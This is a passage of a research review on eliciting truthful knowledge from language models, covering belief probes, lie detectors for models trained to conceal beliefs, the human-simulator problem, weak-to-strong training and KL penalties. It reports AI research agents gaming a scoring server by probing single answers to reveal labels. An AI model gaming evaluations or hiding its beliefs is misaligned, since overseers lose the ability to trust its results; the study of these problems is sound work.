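A model might have information about its own uncertainty and never mention it. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) looked for this in a 318-million-parameter model that they trained only on classical Chinese. They measured its perplexity, which is two to the power of the average loss in bits per token, on descriptions of 92 real historical events and 92 invented ones. Perplexity averaged 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones, and 133 for a third group in which real people did fictional things, such as a famous poet presenting the emperor with the art of flying.

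They also asked the model questions and counted phrases such as "not known" or "never heard of". These appeared in 8.3 per cent of its answers to familiar kinds of question and 3.5 per cent of its answers to unfamiliar ones, such as what a smartphone is. Classical officials often began a confident reply with "this foolish minister does not know", and the model had apparently learned this courtesy along with the setting in which they used it. Seven English and Japanese models showed no significant difference between the two kinds of question, and the largest English model gave the population of Mars as 6.6 billion.

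The experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title. "Internal" here refers to how improbable a prompt is under the model, which is calculated from its output probabilities rather than its activations. Familiar wording may also explain much of the gap. A phrase from one of the real events appears 40 times in the training text, while the matching phrase from an invented event never appears. The difference in hedging comes from seven successive snapshots of a single training run, which aren't independent, and Chen and colleagues describe the difference as suggestive. Other researchers can't easily check it because the model's weights aren't available.

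Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn to say "I don't know" from text alone and needs explicit training for it. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that hedging phrases in a base model's output follow the habits of the people who wrote its training text. That claim is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' results, because a base model's confidence can show in how often its answers agree rather than in the wording of any one answer. Chen and colleagues drew at least 30 answers to each question but counted only the hedges. Checking whether the answers disagreed more on unfamiliar subjects would have been more informative.

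### Whether there is a belief to report

Everything so far assumes that the network has something like a belief that its answers might or might not express. In 2023, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann questioned whether anyone had found one. They examined a probe that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The training statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On common facts, the probe's accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated statements, even when it had trained on other negations. Contrast-Consistent Search was also fragile when they negated statements.

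They don't think the search is hopeless. A common objection is that a language model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people still came to track the truth about many things because it was useful. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

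- Accuracy requires it to be mostly right on settled questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence requires it to respect logic, so that it gives "A and B" the same value as "B and A" and the opposite value to the negation.
- Uniformity requires the same method of reading it to work on different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use requires the model to rely on it when deciding what to write.

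The standard of use rules out a probe that finds a pattern with no effect on the output. But a representation of what log-keepers think could meet all four standards, just as it could satisfy Contrast-Consistent Search. It would be accurate on settled questions about the sea, readable in the same way across subjects, and constantly used to predict replies. Herrmann and Levinstein recognize this problem and point out that "true" and "true and believed by most Westerners" will apply to the same statements on any list of settled facts.

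Methods have improved since then, but not enough to remove the doubt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models that researchers had trained to conceal a belief. Cooney confirmed these beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had worked well on models prompted to lie, but they did much worse on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning reached 82 per cent accuracy, partly because confirming beliefs from that reasoning favoured those that appear in it. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

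### Sixteen answers and one number

Another approach is to ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it does. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) gave an early sign that it might, finding that larger models more often answered related questions about the same fact consistently. Two studies in 2026 tested the idea properly.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models descriptions of patients. They asked for the probability of a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the patient. If the stated probability p contains everything the model knows about the disease, then the decision a should carry no further information about whether the patient really has it, θ:

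a ⊥ θ | p.

If a model gives several patients a 30 per cent chance of being ill, and those it sends for treatment are ill more often than those it sends home, its decisions draw on information that the stated probability leaves out. Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions contained such extra information about the diagnosis, but that the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. The second condition is that the decisions should shift systematically as the stated probability rises.

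This test could also reveal latent knowledge without access to a model's activations. For the ships, researchers could ask the model how likely each crew is to fall sick and, separately, whether to send a doctor. If, among ships with the same stated risk, crews fell sick more often on those the model chose to send a doctor to, its decisions would depend on information, perhaps about lemons, that its stated risks leave out.

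Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred the belief instead of taking the stated probability at face value. They used three tasks: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per task, they put 16 separate prompts to the model. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the responses to a case. For a yes-or-no decision j,

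log[Pⱼ / (1 − Pⱼ)] = αⱼ + βⱼ · log[z / (1 − z)],

where Pⱼ is the probability that the model chooses "yes", αⱼ and βⱼ are constants for that prompt, and βⱼ is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

If the responses had nothing in common, no value of z could explain them. To test whether one could, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

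They also asked how much of this one plain question could recover. With C₁ for the share of pairs ordered correctly using only the stated probability, and C for the share using all the other responses, the fraction recovered is

(C₁ − 0.5) / (C − 0.5).

For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of the above-chance accuracy of all the responses together. For example, if all the responses together ordered 90 per cent of pairs correctly, the stated probability alone would order at least 86 per cent correctly. So, at least in these tasks, asking a strong model for a probability is a good way to find out what its decisions will be based on. This was much less reliable for weak models.

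Weak models also responded to the way a choice was framed. A bet that wins four points if a patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the chance of illness is above 20 per cent. Ordering a test is worthwhile above the same threshold if missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Yet weaker models often required a higher probability to take the bet than to order the test. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

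If we judge beliefs by their effects on behaviour, these results show that capable models have something that works like a belief, but they don't show whose belief it is. An ordinary log-keeper who thinks there's a 10 per cent chance that lemons help will say so, decline to pay much for them, and refuse to bet on them at odds of less than nine to one. A network that predicted this person well would give the same 16 answers as a network that had reached the mistaken view itself, so the inferred z would be 0.1 for both.

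Part of the belief may belong to a single conversation rather than to the network or a character. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them.

Similarly, a model's activations are harder to interpret when it plays a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models answering as people whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when they had to distinguish true and false answers given by the same character.

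Smolin and Wilder's method could help answer this if researchers repeated the 16 prompts with the answers assigned to different characters, such as a log-keeper, a surgeon and a quack, and inferred z for each. Any part of z that changed with the character would belong to the character, while a part that stayed the same would be more likely to be the model's own view. It might also be an opinion shared by the authors behind all three characters.

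## Does training on checkable answers teach truth or the checker's opinion?

A model trained on questions whose answers people can check may become a direct translator, which outputs what the model represents as true, or a human simulator, which outputs what its evaluators would believe. Christiano and colleagues introduced both terms in 2021 while looking for a training method that would reliably produce a direct translator.

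### Two reporters with the same score

In the guarded diamond example, a neural network predicts what the camera will show. Developers attach a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The developers train the reporter on simple break-ins, where anyone watching the video can tell what happened.

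Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human evaluators each model the world with a network of linked variables. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while the evaluators have a single variable for where the diamond is. The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and converts its position into "in the room" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator uses only the predicted video to infer what a person would conclude from watching it. The two give the same answers about every simple break-in. But if a thief puts a convincing picture in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

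If the training labels contain mistakes that a model could predict, the human simulator gets a lower training loss than the direct translator. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong in this way, and each reporter always gives 99 per cent probability to its preferred answer. A reporter's loss is then log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits higher when the label disagrees with that answer than when it agrees. The human simulator matches the 20 wrong labels and the direct translator doesn't, so the direct translator's total loss is about 133 bits higher. If the labels contain no mistakes, the totals are equal, and the result depends on which reporter the training algorithm finds more easily.

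Better labels help only up to a point. A trusted person could attack the vault and then label the video, since the attacker knows what really happened. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the camera's software has 100 weaknesses. The attacker uses number 9, while an observer thinks to check only 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulated this observer would give the wrong answer. A reporter that simulated a more patient observer, who checked all 100, would give the right one, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. On the ships, a surgeon could secretly make a crew ill and label the resulting log, but only using causes of illness that surgeons already know.

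### Simplicity, speed and what pretraining has built

If the two reporters get the same score, developers might still favour the direct translator by penalising another property of the human simulator, such as its complexity. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and ours. But that mapping may grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, the definition of "diamond" in those terms could be very long. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the human simulator could be simpler if the predictor is large enough.

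A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. The direct translator can look up conclusions the predictor has already computed, but with 10¹³ variables even a lookup may be slow. The human simulator has to compute from scratch what a person would infer, which may or may not be slow. Christiano and colleagues thought a cleverly chosen dataset might make this slow enough for the penalty to favor the direct translator, but they left the question open.

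Another proposal rewards reporters for relying on conclusions from early in the predictor's calculation. The theft happens before the video that conceals it, so a direct translator should be able to answer sooner than a reporter that predicts what people will believe. The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter that predicts people's beliefs can therefore answer "safe" before a direct translator can answer.

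The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator ignores most of that state. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video, so its answers would vary without being more honest.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal for which they could describe a plausible failure, even an unlikely one. Their counterexamples show that none of these penalties guarantees a direct translator, but not that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator. The researchers found it plausible that a reporter would translate the predictor's existing understanding.

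For a language model, whether training produces the direct translator or the human simulator depends largely on what the model learned in pretraining. The diamond predictor learned from video, so it probably does little modeling of people's opinions before the developers attach the reporter. The base model in the ships example already answers "no" to the question about lemons, as the log-keepers did, so it needs almost no change to simulate trainers who share that opinion. The direct translator has to connect the same question to whatever part of the network predicts sickness. Pretraining may also have produced a general concept of truth that makes the direct translator easier to learn, but for a popular misconception the human simulator still seems easier.

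### Two impossibility theorems

In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues proved two theorems about this kind of training. In their example, a model judges whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer supplies the labels. They call a model that predicts the evaluator's verdict an "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator could also be a program or another model. They call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every set of conditions considered. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable, even if that answer is wrong.

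The first theorem is about evaluators who make learnable mistakes. Let x be everything the model sees and E the engineer's verdict. If the model earns 1 for matching the verdict and 0 otherwise, its expected reward for answering y is

P(E = y | x).

The truth affects this reward only by influencing the engineer. When the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, giving that verdict earns more reward, so every robustly capable agent will give it.

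A mistake has to be predictable to have this effect. Suppose the engineer overlooks a certain bug at random 30 per cent of the time. Calling the code incorrect then earns 0.7 on average and calling it correct earns 0.3, so the honest answer still pays better. But if the engineer misses the bug 80 per cent of the time in long files, a capable model will learn to call long files with that bug correct. The trainers' opinion of lemons is a learnable mistake of this sort, since they would mark "yes" wrong every time. (Fine-tuning that minimises log loss copies even random mistakes to some extent, because the best prediction in the first case gives "correct" a probability of 0.3.)

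In the second theorem, the engineer now labels every training example correctly but would be wrong about some code outside the training set, such as code in which somebody has hidden a subtle failure. A model that says what is true and a model that says what the engineer would say then earn the same reward throughout training. If the training method does not favor one robustly capable agent over another, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

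Indifference means that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of the agents that do perfectly on the training examples. The theorem follows almost immediately from this assumption, because the evaluation simulator is one of those agents. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the simulator. The paper's abstract leaves out the indifference condition and makes a stronger claim, that no method using feedback on behaviour alone can be certain to produce an honest agent.

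In practice, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, starts from the pretrained network and finds some solutions much more easily than others. In a forum discussion of Contrast-Consistent Search, a reader objected to the assumption that imperfect rewards will select a model that exploits them. The reader argued that rewards strengthen particular computations in the network, so what a model learns depends on which computations it was already using. If pretraining favours honest reporting, the training method might still work, but pretraining could equally favour the evaluation simulator, and we can't determine which from the theorem.

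The argument also applies only to feedback on a model's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to give feedback on its internals, but developers would then need to know which internal features represent the model's beliefs. Developers also cannot simply use the payment schemes that economists use to make honesty a forecaster's best policy. Those schemes need the true outcome to calculate the payment, and they reward honesty in the situation at hand, whereas a trained model has to stay honest when it is no longer being rewarded.

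Finally, the developers and the agent must share a vocabulary, with one unambiguous name for every variable. This is possible for lemons and sickness but not for vitamin C, because the log-keepers have no word for it and couldn't ask about it directly.

### Weak teachers and strong students

The first theorem applies to an agent that has learned to predict every learnable mistake. A network that has had only a little fine-tuning may not have got that far. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much such networks copy in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small language model played the part of the human evaluator. They used its answers, including the wrong ones, to fine-tune a much larger model, and compared the result with the same large model fine-tuned on correct answers. They called their measure the performance gap recovered:

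PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap. A perfect imitator of the teacher would score zero.

The students were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and the tasks included 22 sets of language questions, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer.

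| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% in some cases where the models were closer in size | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
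| Preferences between responses | About 10% | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, which added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points |

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, although they were trained only to match their teachers' answers. But they also copied some mistakes. With plain fine-tuning, students' rate of agreement with their teachers was often higher than the teachers' accuracy. If a teacher is right on 70 per cent of questions and the student agrees with it on 80 per cent, the two must share a mistake on at least 10 per cent.

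Longer training made this worse when the two models were far apart in size. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language questions, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that peak requires the correct answers. The first theorem implies that plain fine-tuning with unlimited data should produce a perfect imitator.

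The confidence loss reduced this copying by also training the student on its own current answers. In simplified form, the loss on a yes-or-no question is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂),

where f is the student's probability of "yes", w is the teacher's, and f̂ is the student's preferred answer written as 1 or 0. CE is the cross-entropy, the average log loss when the second argument supplies the probabilities of the two labels. Adding the two terms has the same effect as training towards a single target, (1 − α)w + αf̂. Suppose the teacher wrongly gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student favours "yes". Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3. With α = 0.5 the target is 0.65, so the student can keep its correct answer.

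The lemon question shows the limit of this method. The base model initially favours "no", and so do the trainers, so both terms of the loss make the model more confident in the wrong answer. The method can protect a correct answer that the student already favours, but it cannot draw out knowledge that doesn't yet affect the student's answers.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used the confidence loss and a GPT-2-level teacher to get GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's performance on the language questions. The gains may not carry over to every model, since *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports only slight ones with small models from the GPT-2 series.

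In one of the 2023 experiments, a linear probe trained on correct labels to read the base model's activations reached 72 per cent accuracy on a subset of the language tasks, compared with 82 per cent for fine-tuning on correct labels. After the model was fine-tuned on the weak teacher's labels, a new probe trained on correct labels reached 78 per cent. Fine-tuning on imperfect labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, although the model had also learned some of the teacher's mistakes. Training the new probe still required correct labels, so this doesn't by itself solve the trainers' problem.

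### Why small models may be too kind a test

A small model's mistakes are probably harder to imitate than a person's. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting another model's errors, at least from limited data, and its largest students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. GPT-4 had presumably read very little text by GPT-2-sized models and a huge amount by people, so it had much less practice predicting a small model's mistakes than a log-keeper's opinion. As models get better at predicting people, they could become more likely to learn the checker's opinion instead of the truth.

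The pretraining text probably also contained the answers to many of the tasks, at least indirectly. To test whether students could improve without having seen such answers, the researchers used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to teach vision models that had learned from images without labels. These students also performed much better than their teacher. This makes it less likely that answers in the pretraining text explain the whole effect, though the experiment still used categories that people recognise easily.

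A harder version of the test would use teachers whose mistakes the student can already predict well. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on labels containing common medical misconceptions, and another on labels with the same number of errors made by a small model. If the first copy learned many more of the errors, the good results with small-model teachers would be weak evidence about human teachers. The size of the difference would also show how much pretraining favours the human simulator.

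### Automating the search for a better method

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found much better methods for a version of the weak-to-strong problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 their own workspaces, a shared forum and a server that scored their results. The teacher was a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods to predict preferences between chat responses and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents reached 97 per cent after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

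Many of the methods compared the teacher's labels with information from the student. One that recovered 93 per cent began with a Contrast-Consistent Search probe on the student's activations and gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the teacher agreed. It then adjusted the student so that its answers were confident and didn't change when the two responses were swapped. A set of log-keepers' opinions could also be consistent in this way.

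The score of 97 per cent overstates what the method could do without correct answers. The agents couldn't see the labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how accurate they were. Some trained from many random starting points, kept the model that scored best, and used it to train the next one. Others changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and on a coding task the agents ran the code.

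Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the team detected and disqualified such entries. It also reports how the agents' methods performed on tasks the agents hadn't used in the search. The best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding, while the second best recovered 75 per cent on mathematics and made coding performance worse. The researchers could adjust the settings for each task but not the methods. These results are good evidence that at least one method captured something more general than the quirks of the original dataset.

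When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they measured the base model's preferences too crudely by requiring it to answer A or B with a single token. The method didn't get the useful signal it needs from the student to correct the teacher's labels. An agent can search for such methods quickly on questions with known answers, but it has no comparable score to guide the search on questions like the one about lemons.

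### From easy questions to hard ones

People can avoid unreliable labels by training a model only on questions easy enough for them to answer, and relying on it to generalize to harder ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization. In an early study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that training on easy questions recovered 70 to 100 per cent of the improvement that training on hard questions gave over an unsupervised baseline. Easy questions could even be the better choice when labels for hard questions were noisy or expensive. The benefit may begin to decline when the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions is large enough.

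*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) adds that results depend on how developers use easy questions. Models trained to solve easy problems often fail on hard ones. Sun and colleagues instead trained an evaluator on easy mathematics problems and used it to guide a second model on harder ones. On problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty, this method used human supervision only on levels 1 to 3, yet outperformed two standard methods trained on all five levels. Recognising a good step may carry over to new problems better than producing one.

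A larger study has since found less hopeful results. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty, using answers from thousands of language models. Their method was item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Neither training on easy questions nor training on hard ones consistently improved results across the full range of difficulty.

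The studies may conflict less than they seem, because they measure difficulty differently. The 2024 work on easy data used some measures based on people and others based on models, and found that they ranked different questions as hardest. Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty only by the models' success. When a model fails a question that nearly every model gets wrong, the cause may be missing knowledge rather than poor elicitation.

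None of these experiments distinguishes a direct translator from a simulator of a well-informed person, because somebody already knew the answers to the hard questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues also couldn't rule out that their models had memorised some of the hard answers. The lemon question differs from these hard questions because the log-keepers find it easy, and would include it in the easy training set with the wrong label.

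Another set of experiments tested the effect of difficulty separately from that of popular error. Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model, to choose the better of two responses to an instruction, then tested it on 69 changes of subject or format. When the change was large but straightforward, such as from easy puzzles to much harder ones, the model got about 85 per cent of the examples it was capable of getting right. Other changes were designed to expose particular failures, including popular misconceptions and a tendency to agree with the user. On those the model got 53 per cent, which was about chance, and larger models did no better.

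The fine-tuned models seemed to favour responses that resembled internet text. They would have done better overall by choosing whichever response was more probable as pretraining text. So a model can apply a skill learned from easy examples to hard ones without having learned to prefer true answers to common ones. These models are old, and later assistants do much better on common misconceptions, but good results on harder questions alone wouldn't show whether a model had this problem.

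### Stress tests with a competing answer

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tested methods on data containing features other than truth that models could pick up. Some methods, including Contrast-Consistent Search and bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels its own examples, used no labels. The easy-to-hard method trained a probe on simple labeled comparisons of numbers and applied it to the harder task. The team also tried combining the two approaches and taking weighted votes among many probes.

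The researchers began with school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. This made most methods over 10 percentage points less accurate. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. The problems were the same throughout, so the model's mathematical ability can't explain the difference. The character's opinion seems to have been more salient to the model than the punctuation or the tense, as in Farquhar and colleagues' earlier experiments.

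The second test used short statements about politics from a fact-checking site. Each was labeled for accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels were unrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning label better than the accuracy label. Asking about accuracy instead had much less effect than one would want, and the answers still matched the leaning label better for every method except votes among probes based on the main directions of variation in the activations.

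This failure could be partly because Llama 3.1 8B, the model in this test, lacks the information needed to determine whether a politician's remark about a budget was accurate. A method that has to divide the statements anyway will divide them by some other feature. A developer couldn't tell from the labels alone that this had happened. The methods had similar trouble with online comments, where most produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked for sexual explicitness. The voting method that had worked on the political statements did not fix this.

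Canavan and colleagues also changed the proportion of true and false examples. Real data may contain very few examples of the error that developers most want to find. In their test, the models had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe ranked a malicious sequence below a safe one more than 75 per cent of the time, and only with the larger model. It did so 87 per cent of the time with a model of 70 billion parameters and 67 per cent with one of 8 billion. This probe had an advantage because it trained on separate data, so the shortage of malicious examples couldn't affect it.

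The third challenge in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) was to recognise questions that have no settled answer. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions and looked for methods that gave confident scores to the solutions and intermediate ones to the opinions. They measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics, so a method equally confident about both would get around 50 per cent. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60 per cent, although some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers report that bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some other methods had only learned to tell mathematics from politics.

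This result also weakens the earlier proposal to identify a model's own view by its confidence on questions that people can't answer. High confidence on such questions may only mean that the method has found a political preference or the question's topic.

The tests covered prompts and probes on Llama 3.1 models but not fine-tuning, so they don't directly evaluate Internal Coherence Maximization as its makers used it, or the confidence loss from the weak-to-strong work. Mixing arithmetic with political opinions is also rather artificial. But both untested methods favour answers the model already tends to give, so they have no obvious protection against a salient opinion.

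Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. They could detect the failures in their own tests because they had the correct labels. Trainers who thought lemons were useless would see a model give that answer with high confidence and would probably conclude that the training had worked.

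## Does staying close to the pretrained model help?

When trainers may be rewarding wrong answers, an easy precaution is to limit how far training can move the model. The pretrained model contains a lot of information its trainers don't know, so a tuned model that stays close to it might keep more of that information when the labels are wrong.

Developers can keep a tuned model close to the pretrained one by stopping training early, penalising changes in its output probabilities, or averaging its weights with the original ones. Many already do this for other reasons, such as keeping the model's writing fluent and limiting the loss of calibration.

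### The KL penalty

In reinforcement learning without other constraints, a model's best strategy is to give the answer with the highest reward, r, every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities. Training then maximises

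E[r(y)] − β·D(π‖π₀),

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the pretrained and tuned probabilities of answer y, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (here with natural logarithms), and β sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best π. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so the marginal value of probability must be the same for every answer:

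r(y) − β·log[π(y)/π₀(y)] = constant.

Rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. So training multiplies each pretrained probability by a factor that depends on the reward, then rescales.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. If one answer earns 1 and the other 0, the evidence favours the first by e^(1/β) to 1, which is 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and 1.1 to 1 at β = 10. If supervisors are right nine times in ten, the odds should be 9 to 1, which requires a β of about 0.46. But this assumes that the supervisors' mistakes are unrelated to the pretrained model's. On the lemon question, the log-keepers who wrote the corpus and the trainers who mark the answers share one opinion, so the update counts that opinion twice.

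### When the supervisor rewards the wrong answer

Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, and a mistaken supervisor gives the false answer a reward of 1 and the true one 0. If the pretrained model gives the truth a probability of q, the best tuned model gives it

q / [q + (1 − q)·e^(1/β)].

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the matching formula for a supervisor who rewards the truth. That formula has e^(−1/β) instead. The table applies both formulas to two pretrained models.

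| Truth before tuning | Supervisor rewards | Truth at β = 1 | At β = 2 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | the false answer | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 0.70 | the true answer | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | the false answer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | the true answer | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

In the first row, a stronger penalty preserves the model's preference for the true answer. The model favours the false answer at β = 1 but still favours the true one at β = 2. The preference switches at a β of about 1.2.

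The third row shows the lemon question. With mistaken trainers, the probability of "yes" falls to 0.04 at β = 1. A stronger penalty brings it back towards 0.1, but never above that. Penalizing changes to a model's outputs can therefore protect knowledge that already appears in the pretrained model's answers, but it can't bring out knowledge that is missing from them.

The penalty also limits how much the model improves when the supervisor is right. At β = 10, even trainers who know that lemons work would raise the probability of "yes" only from 0.10 to 0.11. Developers usually have to choose β without knowing which of their labels are wrong.

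Easy-to-hard training might avoid the trainers' mistake if it left out the lemon question. But if a KL penalty still applies to that question, it works against generalization, because when both answers get the same reward, the optimum is the pretrained distribution, which favours "no". In practice the penalty usually covers only the prompts used in training, and a network can't adjust each answer separately, so its answer about lemons may still change, in a direction the formula doesn't predict.

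The direction of the divergence matters too. The standard penalty, D(π‖π₀), is called reverse KL and mainly discourages answers the pretrained model rarely gives. Forward KL, D(π₀‖π), discourages the model from dropping answers it used to give. With a strong penalty, they have nearly the same effect on the lemon question. But at β = 0.1, the probability of "yes" falls to about 5 in a million with the reverse penalty, compared with about 9 in a thousand with the forward penalty.

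That difference could matter if better-informed trainers later use reinforcement learning to elicit the answer. They would see a "yes" about once in 110 attempts from the second model and once in 200,000 from the first. A forward penalty could therefore keep a rare true answer from becoming too rare to reinforce, though it can't make the answer more common.

### Averaging the weights

Developers can also move a finished model part of the way back. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θ₁ for the tuned ones, the averaged weights are

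θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁,

where α = 0 gives the original model and α = 1 the tuned one. This requires no further training. A 2021 method called WiSE used it on image models, which often became worse at unfamiliar kinds of images after fine-tuning.

Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with its pretrained weights generally works, although the midpoint between two good sets of weights can be bad. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that the fine-tuned model stays in the same basin of the loss landscape, so no barrier of high loss lies between the two. The paper studies an object detector that had become worse at recognising things outside its fine-tuning vocabulary. Averaging its weights with the pretrained ones recovered 6.3 points in one test and 2.7 in another.

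In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers tuned an image model on 200 bird species. Averaging the tuned model equally with the original raised one of its scores on a held-out set of birds from 71.6 to 82.3. The corresponding score on the birds it had trained on went from 91.1 to 91.5. Averaging recovered much of the model's general ability without new training, so the tuning had evidently not destroyed that ability.

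A test on a language model was less successful. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model that became much worse at finding answers in a passage after reinforcement learning with another AI model as the judge. Its scores on four benchmarks fell by 24 to 38 points. Averaging its weights equally with those of the parent model recovered 41 per cent of the loss on average, while distillation, which needed new training text, recovered 84 per cent. Moving the weights even further from the parent model than tuning had done made the loss about a third larger. Part of the loss came from the format of the answers rather than from what the model knew.

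The judge in that experiment ignored an ability that the developers cared about, which is a milder fault than rewarding wrong answers. Under mistaken supervision, averaging would probably act much like a stronger penalty. If the log-odds of an answer changed evenly between the two sets of weights, averaging them equally would have the same effect as doubling β. A model whose probability of giving the true answer had fallen from 0.70 to 0.46 would rise back to 0.59, and one that had fallen from 0.10 to 0.04 would rise back to 0.06. Real networks aren't this regular, so an averaged model could in principle do better than both of the models it came from. But there is little reason to expect the average of two models that both favor the wrong answer to favor the right one.

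### Training on faulty labels

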